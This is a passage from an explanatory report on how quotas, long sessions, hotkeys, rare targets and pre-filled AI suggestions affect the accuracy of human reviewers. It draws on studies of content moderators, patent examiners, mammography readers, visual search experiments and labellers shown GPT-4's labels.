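The interviews don't show how many errors result, because nobody rechecked the moderators' decisions against known answers or compared them with those of moderators who had no quota. The claim that some moderators take shortcuts rests on observation and the moderators' own explanations, but the claim that they learn to predict their auditors is inferred from how the score works. The closest evidence for it is Chatterjee and colleagues' finding that moderators favoured content they could handle quickly without attracting a supervisor's attention.

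Chatterjee and colleagues suggest giving every type of enforcement the same number of steps, so that moderators have no reason to prefer one for its speed. In *The People Behind the Screens*, the international union federation UNI Global Union goes further, saying companies should abolish unrealistic quotas and drop all productivity targets for the most disturbing material.

### Patent examiners with less time per application

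Much better data exist for patent examiners. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed individual examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office as promotions reduced the time they had for each application.

These examiners also have a quota. In an earlier draft, Frakes and Wasserman explain that an examiner earns up to two credits for an application, traditionally one for the first written decision and one when the case ends. The office strongly encourages examiners to meet their credit target every two weeks, but they can spend longer on one application if they make up the time on others. They spend an average of 19 hours on each application.

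The time allotted for an application depends on the technical field and on the examiner's grade on the General Schedule (GS), the pay scale for US government employees. Each promotion cuts the time by 10 to 15%, so an examiner at GS-14 gets about half as long as one at GS-7. For an application about artificial intelligence, a GS-7 examiner gets 45.1 hours and a GS-14 examiner gets 23.4.

Granting a patent takes less work than refusing one. The law presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner who cannot give a reason for refusal has to grant the patent. Obviousness is one of the hardest reasons to prove, because the examiner usually has to find several earlier documents that each cover part of the invention, then argue that a person with ordinary skill in the field would have thought of combining them.

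Frakes and Wasserman analysed more than 1.1 million applications, of which examiners granted about 68%. The table gives the time allowed in one of the simplest fields and the rise in the grant rate across all fields. Both grant-rate columns compare examiners with their own earlier record, and the last one also accounts for their years of experience.

| Grade | Hours allowed, compound tools | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 (percentage points) | The same, adjusted for experience |
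|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13 with some power to sign off decisions | 11.0 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

The analysis follows the same examiners over time, so differences between people who win promotion and those who don't can't explain the pattern. Senior examiners also don't seem to get better applications, since supervisors assign cases largely at random within each technical group. Frakes and Wasserman also found that promotion came with no meaningful change in features of applications that examiners cannot influence, such as whether the applicant had already filed in Europe or Japan.

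The timing of the changes in grant rates is the most persuasive evidence that time pressure matters. Examiners' grant rates jump at each promotion and eventually drift down while they stay at the same grade. From their ninth year at GS-14, examiners' grant rates are over five percentage points lower than when they arrived. If examiners were becoming more lenient with age, the rates would climb steadily. Higher pay doesn't explain the jumps either, because pay keeps rising during those years at GS-14 while the time allowance stays the same. The researchers suggest that examiners gradually learn to find good reasons for refusal, until the next promotion takes away some of the time they need to do so.

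Promotion to the higher grades also brings less supervision. From the middle of GS-13, examiners can sign off some decisions themselves, and at GS-14 they can sign off all of them. This could explain only part of the rise in patents granted, because nearly half of the experience-adjusted rise has already happened by GS-12, before any formal change in supervision. Obviousness refusals, which take the most time, also decline most consistently, and an examiner who had merely stopped caring would have little reason to single them out. Frakes and Wasserman accept that supervisors might informally relax their checks at the lower grades too, but to produce the same pattern, supervisors would have to relax them suddenly at each promotion and then tighten them again over the following years.

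The adjusted figure of 10.3 points is safer to quote, although it depends on grouping experience into two-year blocks. At the lowest grades, it also depends on the minority of examiners who stayed there long enough for the researchers to separate experience from promotion. Frakes and Wasserman use the larger, unadjusted estimates to calculate that giving everyone the GS-7 allowance would mean 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year.

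Hurried examiners might have granted more patents because they made fewer unjustified refusals. To test this, the researchers looked at US patents whose inventors had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices use similar standards but spend more on each application. Patents granted by examiners at GS-14 were seven percentage points less likely to succeed at both foreign offices than those granted by examiners at GS-7. The average success rate was 44%. The extra patents were therefore probably weaker than usual, though a foreign refusal doesn't prove that a US patent is invalid.

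More time might save more money than it costs. In later research described by Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, the same researchers estimated that more thorough examination would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million, just from less litigation and less work on applications.

The size of the patent effect won't carry over to moderation, because examining a patent takes hours and moderating an item takes seconds, but the direction probably will. When a quota leaves less time for each item, reviewers more often choose the answer that takes the least work, which is a grant at the patent office and could be either answer in a moderation queue. The patent results also suggest that a tighter quota can have this effect without any change in rewards, because promotion tightens examiners' quotas but leaves the structure of their bonuses the same. Paying for accuracy might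 not undo the harm, since a bonus didn't improve how people checked AI suggestions in at least one experiment.

### Long sessions

Quotas also keep people at the same task for hours. During the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. They also did worse after half an hour. Psychologists call this decline in detection over time the vigilance decrement, and regulators have based rules on it, such as requiring airport baggage screeners to take breaks from the screen every 20 to 30 minutes.

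Radiology experiments offer some evidence that detection declines during long sessions. In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) reanalysed six experiments, combined into five datasets. Readers sped up by 9 to 23% over a session in all four datasets that recorded time. In sessions of 60 to 100 cases, they either caught fewer abnormalities or raised fewer false alarms over time. The largest change was in sessions of 100 chest CT scans, where the catch rate fell by 41 percentage points. Sessions of 27 or 50 mammograms showed no such decline, and the catch rate rose in the 27-case sessions. But 41 to 76% of the cases in these test sets were abnormal, and the readers knew that no patient would suffer if they missed something.

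Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database, but only four earlier studies from real workplaces. They analysed the English screening records, which cover 360 experts and more than a million women. They counted each expert's cases from their last break of at least 20 minutes and looked for changes over the first 200.

As the experts read more cases, they recommended fewer women for further tests without detecting significantly fewer cancers. The recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.99% by the 40th case and 3.24% by the 200th. The mean reading time fell from 73.7 seconds to 55.1. In a national programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the first and last recall rates amounts to 28,400 unnecessary recalls.

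For about half the women, the two experts read each batch in opposite orders, so a woman who came early for one came late for the other. Both experts still recalled fewer women as they went on, which suggests that the decline wasn't caused by easier cases late in the session. The decline also appeared in both short and long sessions, so it can't be explained only by experts with low recall rates choosing to work longer.

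Taylor-Phillips and colleagues explain the change as a shift in the decision threshold. After many clear mammograms, experts expect the next one to be clear too, so they stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they recall anyone. The sensitivity measure d′ showed no corresponding change. The higher threshold leads experts to miss few additional cancers if they begin by recalling many women with only slight signs of disease, because they stop recalling those women first.

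The study found no significant fall in cancer detection, but it could have missed a moderate one. The estimated odds ratio for detecting a cancer was 0.998 for every five extra cases, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 cases, this compounds to a fall of about 8% in the odds, with an interval from a fall of about 21% to a rise of 3%. The interval is this wide even with a million women because only about 8 in 1,000 had a cancer that screening found.

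### The Norwegian data and the trial of case order

Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches*, did find a small loss in 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists in Norway. Between the 10th and 100th case of a session, the cancers each radiologist flagged fell from 4.0 to 3.8 per 1,000 readings, and false alarms fell from 5.4% to 4.6% of readings. Very roughly, each extra missed cancer came with 40 fewer false alarms. A false alarm does less harm in Norway than it might elsewhere, because a consensus meeting screens out many of them before anyone contacts the woman.

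A fall of 5% over 90 cases is well within the range the English data allow, so the two studies are consistent. They also agree on the cause. The formulas for d′ and c give the following values for the Norwegian rates.

| Position in session | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Median reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.8 | 0.21 | 35 seconds |
| 60th | 87.7% | 4.8% | 2.8 | 0.25 | 27 seconds |
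| 150th | 85.9% | 4.1% | 2.8 | 0.33 | 23 seconds |

The radiologists remained about as good at telling cancers from healthy tissue, but they became more reluctant to flag anything. Backmann and colleagues estimate that faster reading accounts for only 17% of the decline in detected cancers.

These catch rates are too high because the researchers could count a miss only if the other radiologist had flagged the same woman, so cancers that both overlooked do not appear in the data. The order of the cases is also a problem. Radiologists found about twice as many cancers per reading in the first three cases of a session as in those after the 66th, and Backmann and colleagues suspect that coworkers had sometimes alerted the radiologists to suspicious mammograms, which they then read first. The researchers left the first three cases out of their models, but if radiologists did move suspicious mammograms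 to the front, there were still fewer cancers to find in the rest of the session.

If readers get worse during a session, two readers who work through the same cases in opposite orders should catch more of each other's mistakes, because each reads early the cases the other reads late. The English records come from a trial of this idea. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014), in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, planned it for about 1.1 million women, which they calculated would be enough to measure an increase of one detected cancer per 2,000 women. Software randomly assigned each batch of mammograms to be read by both readers in the same order or in opposite orders. The researchers expected opposite orders to produce more disagreements between the readers and therefore reveal more cancers.

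Backmann and colleagues report that reversing the order of each batch for one of the two experts made no difference to cancer detection, recall or disagreement. This fits with the absence of a clear decline in detection, but it is not a strong test of long sessions. The median batch had only 35 women, and experts often read several batches without a break, so both could still be tired when they reached the last one. Most centres also let the second expert see the first one's decision, which may have hidden some disagreements.

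### Whether the mammography result applies to reviewers under a quota

The English experts had several advantages that many reviewers lack. They could spend as long as they thought necessary on each mammogram, within the limits of a heavy workload, and could choose when to stop. All of them had to read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, and experienced readers can often tell within a fraction of a second that an image looks abnormal, which helps them search in the right places. They also knew that a missed cancer could harm a real patient. Because everyone in the study worked under these conditions, it can't show how much each condition contributed.

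A little evidence about pace comes from airport security. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a field study of 22 baggage screeners who looked for simulated weapons and controlled the timing of the images. The screeners showed little sign of a decline when the workload was low or moderate, but a decline developed when it was high. In the radiology experiments, the largest decline came from a task in which people had less control because chest CT scans scrolled past at a fixed speed. That task differed from the others in many ways, though, so the scrolling may not be the reason.

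The same airport study compared screeners who worked for 20 minutes with others who could work for up to an hour and take a break when they wanted. Both groups detected about the same share of simulated weapons, and screeners said they felt more engaged when they could decide when to stop. Laboratory experiments generally find that breaks help, whether people choose them or not, although some have found no benefit.

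The experts' freedom to choose when to stop also affects how to interpret the mammography data. An expert who felt tired after 80 cases could take a break, so the readings at position 150 come from people who felt able to go on. Comparing sessions of similar length accounts for some differences between experts, but it can't show what would have happened if the tired ones had been made to continue. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting experts read up to 200 cases in a row if they wish, but the data don't support requiring it.

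Harder items may tire people sooner. In *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, readers' results tended to agree less well with the true diagnosis when they read more than 50 scans in one batch. Each of these scans contains more images than a mammogram. Detection also fell over the day among the radiologists who read bowel scans, which took about 20 minutes each.

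A moderator with 1,500 items to clear has little control over pace or breaks. The Colombian moderator who missed his target also received a disciplinary notice for returning from a break a few minutes late. The airport screeners under a high workload are probably a better guide to people in his position than the mammography experts, even though there were only 22 screeners. People who approve a coding agent's actions have also caught fewer bad ones as a session went on, so the decline over time is not limited to reviewing images.

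Even if a reviewer under quota kept the same d′ all day, a shift in threshold might do more harm than it did in breast screening. A reviewer might start by catching 80% of flaws and wrongly flagging 10% of sound items. If that reviewer raised the threshold as much as the Norwegian radiologists did between the 10th and 150th case, the catch rate would fall to about 76% and the false-alarm rate to about 8%. In a queue of 1,000 items with 20 flaws, the reviewer would raise 19 fewer false alarms and, on average, miss slightly less than one more flaw. That is worthwhile if the flaws are typing errors, but not if a single missed flaw can delete a customer's data. In both cases, a manager's dashboard would show a faster reviewer with a higher accuracy score.

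## Hotkeys, repeated answers and the chance to undo

Hotkeys are an easy way to help reviewers meet a quota. A hotkey, such as A for "approve", carries out a command directly, so reviewers don't have to click a button on the screen. It also lets them submit an answer almost as soon as they think of it, and when few outputs in the queue have flaws, that answer is nearly always the same.

### How much time a hotkey saves

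Interface designers can estimate the saving with the keystroke-level model, which breaks a task into small actions and adds up their typical times. DePaul University's *Constants and Rules for performing a GOMS Keystroke Analysis* gives these values:

| Action | Seconds |
|---|---|
| K: press a key or mouse button | 0.2 |
| P: move the pointer to a place on the screen | 1.1 |
| H: move a hand between keyboard and mouse | 0.4 |
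| M: prepare mentally for the next step | 1.35 |

A reviewer with one hand on the mouse needs 1.3 seconds to point at a button and click it (P + K). A hotkey takes 0.2 seconds (K), so it saves 1.1 seconds. If the hand starts on the keyboard, the click takes 1.7 seconds (H + P + K) and the hotkey saves 1.5. Mental preparation takes the same time either way, so it cancels out.

In a review that takes five seconds with the mouse, the hotkey saves 22 to 30% of the time. In a 60-second review, it saves about 2%, and someone who reads a long report before each decision would hardly notice the difference. For the Indian moderators who received 1,500 items in a shift, saving 1.1 seconds per item would add up to more than 27 minutes.

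The model assumes a practised user who makes no errors, so it can't show whether hotkeys change what reviewers catch. They might, because the item stays on the screen for another second while the pointer travels, and the reviewer can still notice something and stop. A key press leaves only a fifth of a second.

There is little direct evidence on how hotkeys affect reviewers' accuracy. Fennedy, Malacria and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Performance and Usage of Input Methods for Soft Keyboard Hotkeys*, cite repeated studies in which hotkeys were faster than menus and toolbars, but add that people don't use them much because they have to remember the keys. Choosing a command is also a different task from judging whether an answer is right.

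In *Tagging Grammatical Functions* (1997), Brants, Skut and Krenn describe a tool for labelling the grammar of German sentences. They considered the keyboard most efficient for assigning labels and the mouse for changing the structure of a sentence, and recommended using one hand for each. The time per sentence fell from about three minutes to two after the team automated more of the labelling and improved the interface. They did not measure how much of the drop came from using the keyboard, or whether people who used it made more mistakes.

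Better evidence on repeated key presses comes from laboratory experiments on visual search, in which people press one of two keys to say whether a display contains a target.

### Why people miss rare targets

In the best-known demonstration of the low-prevalence effect, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search pictures for a tool in a 2005 experiment (described by Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017). People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments found the same effect with letters, driving hazards, baggage images and mammograms, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Experience does little to prevent the effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport screeners too.

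Researchers have three main explanations, which could all be true at once. People may stop searching sooner, press the usual key out of habit, or want stronger evidence before they report a target, as the mammogram readers seemed to do after many clear cases.

Eye-tracking supports the first explanation. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look directly at fewer objects as targets become rarer. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* notes that many misses happen because the person never looked at the target.

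The best source for the second explanation is a review by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, which covers 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They compared searches in which 1 to 30% of displays held a target with searches in which 40 to 60% did. The decision threshold, c, was an average of 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1). Sensitivity, d′, did not reliably change. The true shift in threshold is probably smaller, because the less precise studies reported the largest shifts, which may mean that small studies with weak results went unpublished. The researchers also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified, because data were missing.

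Habit cannot be the whole explanation. If it were, people would also rush to answer "present" when nearly every display contains a target. In *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010), the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes an experiment by Wolfe and Van Wert in which 98% of simulated bags contained a target. People raised more false alarms, as a change in threshold would predict, but they did not answer "present" any faster.

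The effect may also apply to rare types of target. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a mobile game in which players inspect simulated X-rays of luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, so rarity might not explain the whole gap. Still, a reviewer used to catching one common kind of flaw could easily overlook a kind that turns up once a month.

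### Misses that people could correct

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) tested whether people sometimes see a rare target and press the usual key anyway. Twenty young adults looked for a tool, such as a hammer or a saw, among 3 to 18 blurred grey photographs of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. They pressed "/" if they saw a tool and "Z" if they didn't. They could take as long as they liked, but the display vanished when they answered, and the next one appeared half a second later.

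Ten of the participants could press Esc during the next display to reverse their last answer, and the other ten could not. Nobody learned whether an answer was right, but everyone saw a message before each set of 200 displays with how often a tool would appear. Each person searched 200 displays with a tool in half of them, 200 with a tool in 10%, and 1,000 with a tool in 2%.

| Displays with a tool | Missed, no Esc key | Missed at first, with Esc key | Still missed after corrections |
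|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

When tools were rarest, people who could press Esc to correct an answer missed 27% of them at first, then corrected nearly two thirds of those misses without anyone pointing them out. 94% of all corrections fixed a miss.

The timings from the group without the key also suggest that people often knew they had missed a tool. In the 2% block, they took 161 milliseconds longer on the display after a missed tool than on the one before it, although they had not been told they were wrong. Their answers leading up to a miss were also 231 milliseconds faster, on average, than their answers leading up to a tool they found.

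Fleck and Mitroff concluded that many misses of rare targets are errors in responding rather than in seeing, and the corrections are good evidence for that. Their other conclusion, that rarity has no effect on errors when people can correct themselves, goes too far. After corrections, people still missed 10% of the rare tools and only 4% of the common ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but with ten people and 20 rare tools each, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real effect of this size.

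The experiment also shows a weakness in the signal detection measures, because c can rise when people want more evidence or when they press the key too soon. For the group without the Esc key, false alarms fell from 0.70% of empty displays in the 50% block to 0.06% in the 2% block. The group's average rates give a d′ of 3.7 in both blocks, while c rises from 0.6 to 1.4. Taken alone, those figures suggest that people had become more reluctant to report a tool. Yet people in the other group, whose first answers were about as poor, could correct most of their misses a moment later.

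### When the target is harder to see

Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 that people still miss some rare targets even when they can correct their answers. They used simulated baggage images, where a weapon is much harder to find than a hammer is among pieces of fruit. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* summarises the later evidence as showing that the chance to correct had only a marginal effect when the search was difficult. Kunar and colleagues likewise found that self-correction reduced misses but explained only part of the low-prevalence effect.

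The two sides mostly disagree about how common each kind of error is. A correction key can help only if the person has at least dimly noticed the target. Someone who never looked at the weapon, or who mistook it for a hairdryer, has no reason to correct their answer.

People don't notice all their slips. In *Characterizing the behavioural correlates of error awareness* (2026), participants did a task that demanded fast answers and then rated whether each answer had been right. On average, they made 82 errors and recognised 69% of them, but the number of errors each person overlooked ranged from 7 to 95.

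Fleck and Mitroff doubted that slips explain many missed tumours. Radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 images a day, whereas people in the experiment answered 1,400 times in about 80 minutes. Airport screeners work closer to the experiment's pace, taking three to five seconds per bag.

### What this predicts for a queue of AI outputs

The following predictions are inferences from visual search, not results from people reviewing AI output. Fleck and Mitroff's hardest block had 1,000 items and 20 targets, the same as the queue in the earlier examples. Their participants missed an average of 5.4 targets at first and 2 after corrections. If the flaws in a queue were as easy to see as a hammer, a reviewer with an undo key might catch three or four more.

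Some flaws are probably easy to see, such as the label "cat" on a photograph of a dog. Others, such as a wrong emissions figure that can only be checked against a table, require the reviewer to look for evidence. Suppose a reviewer misses 6 of 20 flaws. If five of the misses are slips and the reviewer notices 69% of slips, undo lets them correct about 3.5 misses on average. If only one is a slip, the average falls to about 0.7.

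In such a queue, a reviewer sees an average of 49 sound items for every flawed one. If approving takes one key, the reviewer is likely to speed up during the runs of sound items and sometimes approve an obviously flawed one a moment before noticing the flaw. An undo key would not help with less obvious flaws, which get through because the reviewer has stopped looking for them. People who approve commands from a coding agent are in a similar position, since they approve nearly every prompt.

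How strong the effect would be is less certain. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in threshold when people learned after every answer whether it was right. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, tested this with a letter search in which targets appeared in either 80% or 20% of displays. The 106 people who got feedback missed more targets when targets were rare. The 98 who got none showed no reliable change in misses but raised more false alarms, perhaps because they suspected they were overlooking something.

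Laboratory studies that give constant feedback may exaggerate the problem for reviewers, few of whom learn straight away whether an approval was right. But Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback, and the miss rate still tripled without the Esc key. Their targets were much rarer than Cox's, and they told participants so in advance. A reviewer who has heard that a model is 98% accurate also knows that errors are rare.

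### An undo window

Fleck and Mitroff's Esc key is a good starting point for an undo function. It took one press, worked while the next item was on the screen and needed no confirmation. In a real queue, the software would also have to hold each approval until the reviewer has answered the next item, because undo comes too late if the approval has already published a post or deleted a file.

The participants had to correct themselves from memory because the display had disappeared. Keeping a small copy of the previous item on screen might let reviewers catch more of their slips, but it could also distract them from the current item.

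Undo takes very little time. If each correction takes 1.55 seconds (M + K in the keystroke-level model), fixing 3.4 misses in a queue of 1,000 items takes about five seconds. In the experiment, the first answers of people with the undo key were no worse than those of people without it, but ten people per group is too few to rule out that reviewers take less care when they know they can undo a decision.

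Managers who want to know how often reviewers slip should count the corrections in the software's log instead of asking the reviewers. In *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, people typed words and then said whether they had made an error. They reported no error in 19% of the responses in which they had used the backspace key in one data set, and in 10% of such responses in another.

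### Delays, separate keys and bulk approval

Another option is to make people wait before they can answer, or before the next item appears. The evidence on this is mixed. Caruso and colleagues cite work in which a forced delay reduced the shift in threshold. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007, and slowing people down was not the one that worked. (The successful one, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also raised false alarms.)

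In a version of the slowing experiment that Fleck and Mitroff discuss, people received "speeding tickets" for answering too fast, but their miss rates stayed high. Fleck and Mitroff suggest that people may have been judging the time instead of searching, or may have waited before searching. The extra time may also have been too short to break the habit. A greyed-out button could fail to help reviewers for any of these reasons.

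A one-second delay on each of 1,500 items also adds 25 minutes, nearly all the time the hotkey saved. It makes more sense to delay only the approvals that nobody can reverse.

Putting the approve and reject keys far apart prevents accidental presses of the wrong key, but it probably doesn't stop habitual approvals. Fleck and Mitroff's two keys were already at opposite ends of the bottom row of an American keyboard, and people still pressed the wrong one. Requiring a different movement for each answer, such as a key to reject and a mouse click to approve, might interrupt the habit better. Moving a hand from the keyboard to the mouse each time would add 1.5 seconds to each approval, or about 25 minutes for 980 acceptable items. The reverse arrangement, with a quick key to approve and a slower click to reject, would take less time but would give hurried reviewers another reason to approve.

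Bulk approval lets a reviewer approve a whole page of items at once. It should save almost no time over hotkeys if the reviewer examines every item, according to the keystroke-level model. At 0.2 seconds per key press, approving 20 items one by one takes four seconds, and approving them together takes 0.2 seconds. This saves 0.19 seconds per item, plus any time the software needs to load each one. If reviewers speed up by much more than this after switching to bulk approval, they are probably looking at the items less.

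One argument for bulk approval is that it might weaken the reviewer's expectation that everything is fine. If 2% of items are flawed and the flaws occur at random, a page of 20 has a 33% chance of containing at least one, so the reviewer would have a reason to reject something on about one page in three instead of one item in fifty. But the reviewer also has to check 20 items before giving a single answer, and people who expect to find nothing tend to check fewer of them. A mistaken key press also approves 20 items instead of one, so an undo window matters more for bulk approval than for single items.

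### Asking for the most suspicious part

*Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports three experiments on changing the question people answer, with 41, 40 and 44 adults. Some participants got the normal instruction to say whether a target was present. Others did a "similarity search", picking the object most like the target in every display, whether or not the target was there. People with the normal instruction showed strong low-prevalence effects in all three experiments. With similarity search, the researchers detected no effect in any of them, although the displays were the same. The researchers call the reduction dramatic, but samples of about 40 people can't establish that the effect disappeared entirely.

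The instruction may help because people still have to compare the objects when they feel that a display is probably empty, so they can't stop searching right away. They also can't keep repeating one answer, since the most similar object changes from one display to the next.

A review form could borrow the idea by asking "Which sentence is most likely to be wrong?" before it asks whether to approve the answer. Under the keystroke-level model, choosing a sentence with the mouse adds about 2.7 seconds (M + P + K), and comparing the sentences takes even longer. The added time would be large relative to a five-second review but small relative to one that takes a minute or more.

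It is unknown whether the benefit would carry over from pictures to text. In the experiments, people knew what the target looked like, while a reviewer may not know what kind of flaw to expect. A reviewer who has just named the most suspicious sentence might also become too ready to reject it. The question does not work for omissions, because if a model has left out a drug interaction, the reviewer has no sentence to choose.

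## Default options: suggested labels, pre-filled answers and blurred images

The wording of a question and what is already on the form both affect how hard reviewers look. A default is what the software shows or records unless the reviewer changes it. It can be an answer, such as a label the machine has already selected, or a view, such as a blurred version of a violent photograph.

Some defaults take effect when time runs out. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), participants had 10 minutes per case to decide whether it met each of several legal requirements. (A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit.) After 10 minutes, the software marked every unanswered requirement as satisfied. A participant who never reached a requirement left the same record as one who had checked it and found it satisfied. Recording "not answered"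 would have distinguished the two.

### Four ways to present a suggestion

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment on suggested labels. The researchers varied how strongly a form pushed people towards a machine's answer. They used 200 quotes from conversations in New York about the pandemic and vaccination. Community workers had drawn up 20 labels for such quotes, including "Family & Friends" for speakers who mentioned family or friends as a factor in a health decision. The language model GPT-4 then chose labels for each quote.

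Online workers labelled about 20 quotes each and saw only one version of the form. Five people labelled each quote in each version.

| Version | What the worker saw | Average seconds per quote |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | The quote and an empty form | 54 |
| Suggestion in text | A list headed "Suggested tags" under the quote | 78 |
| Suggestion marked as AI | The same list, headed "Suggested tags from AI" | 79 |
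| Pre-filled | GPT-4's labels already highlighted in the form | 66 |

Schroeder and colleagues describe the last version as both "pre-highlighted" and "pre-filled". These differ because a person who changes nothing in a pre-filled form submits the machine's answer, while an answer that is only highlighted still requires a click. Including repetitions with a second model and a second set of quotes, the study had 410 workers and more than 7,000 annotations.

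Without suggestions, a majority of the five workers chose 40% of GPT-4's labels. When workers could see those labels, the majority chose 81 to 87% of them, depending on the version. All five workers chose 8% of the labels unaided and 38% when the form highlighted them. Telling workers that the labels came from an AI seems to have made little difference, since they found them about as helpful and the majority still accepted more than 80%. Most of the change came from showing any suggestion at all. Highlighting mainly increased the number of labels that all five workers chose.

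The majority figures exaggerate how far each person moved. Suppose that each worker has a 45% chance of choosing one of GPT-4's labels unaided and a 70% chance after seeing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least three of the five choose it rises from 41% to 84%, which is close to the real result. A majority vote normally cancels out individual mistakes, but it amplifies a push that everyone receives in the same direction. (The real workers were not this independent. The same assumption predicts that all five would choose a suggested label only 17% of the time.)

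Suggestions did not save time compared with the empty form, but the comparison is unfair because workers who saw suggestions also had to rate them. Among the versions with suggestions, which all included this extra question, the highlighted one was 12 seconds faster than the plain list. GPT-4 assigned about 2.3 labels per quote, so even if highlighting removed the need to click on them, it would have saved only about three seconds under the keystroke-level model. Workers may have saved the rest by searching the form less, or by thinking less.

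Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident and believed they understood the task better. Both groups failed the comprehension questions about equally often. Passing those questions shows that people were still reading the quotes, but it reveals little about how they handled doubtful labels, because the questions used labels on which nearly everyone had agreed in a trial run.

### Why agreement can rise while accuracy falls

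Suppose three people choose between two labels for each item. Each person is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. A machine is also right 80% of the time. The three people then start to see the machine's answer. Each of them copies it half the time, at random, and judges the other items alone.

| | Each person's accuracy | All three agree | Majority is right | Machine's score against the majority |
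|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 80% | 52% | 90% | 74% |
| Everyone copies half the time | 80% | 64% | 85% | 91% |
| Everyone always copies | 80% | 100% | 80% | 100% |

When three people work alone, a majority vote usually corrects a mistake by one of them, but it can't correct a wrong answer that most of them copied. Copying therefore raises agreement from 52% to 64% without making anyone more accurate, and the majority's error rate rises from about 10% to 15%.

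The last column shows the score the same machine gets when an organisation tests it using the majority's labels as the answer key. The machine is right 80% of the time throughout. Its measured score is a little too low when people work alone, because the majority also makes mistakes, and far too high when they have seen the machine's answers.

Schroeder and colleagues found the same kind of inflation in practice. They compared GPT-4's labels with human labels using F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine precision (the share of the model's labels that the human labels confirm) with recall (the share of the human labels that the model found). The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as text.

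No one has independently established the right answers for these quotes, so the suggestions may have corrected some human mistakes. But the score of another model, Llama 3.1, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the researchers compared it with labels made using its own suggestions. The two models agreed only moderately with each other (F1 of 0.62). It seems more likely that each set of labels moved towards the answers of the model that made the suggestions than that both moved equally towards the right answers.

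The inflation was largest where people and the model had understood a label differently. For "Discussion of post-pandemic future", GPT-4 scored 0.81 whether or not its suggestions had influenced the answer key. For "Trust, Rapport, & Relationships", its score rose from 0.28 to 0.82 when they had. These shifts can also change a study's conclusions. Workers who labelled the quotes without suggestions found only four speakers who had based their decisions on data, making this one of the rarest reasons. Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions in text found 19. A health department could plan a different vaccination campaign depending on which labels it read.

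### Expert labellers and missing topics

Crowdworkers might follow suggestions more readily than specialists do. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) tested four experts in international policy, who assigned 20 topics to the paragraphs of long interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one transcript from scratch and checked and corrected GPT-4's labels on another.

The experts' average agreement with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.44 when they worked alone and 0.72 when they could see its suggested labels. The experiment was small, with four experts and four transcripts, but agreement was higher with suggestions for every expert and on every transcript.

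The experts also sped up, from an average of 96 words per minute to 225, excluding one person who was interrupted. One went only from 110 to 130, while another went from 87 to 330, which is faster than most adults read. At that speed, a person is unlikely to be weighing 20 topics for each paragraph. Choi and colleagues present the speed as a benefit that comes with the drawback of anchoring, but the experts may have saved some of that time by spending less of it forming their own view.

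An earlier stage of the same study shows how a suggestion can affect what people leave out. The experts had to decide which topics the interviews covered. Two started from GPT-4's list of 22 topics, mostly merged or deleted entries instead of adding new ones, and finished with 12. The other two started with no list and finished with 27. All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, five of which did not appear in GPT-4's list in any form. One of the five was policing and surveillance, which took up little of the interviews but which the experts firmly defended during the discussion.

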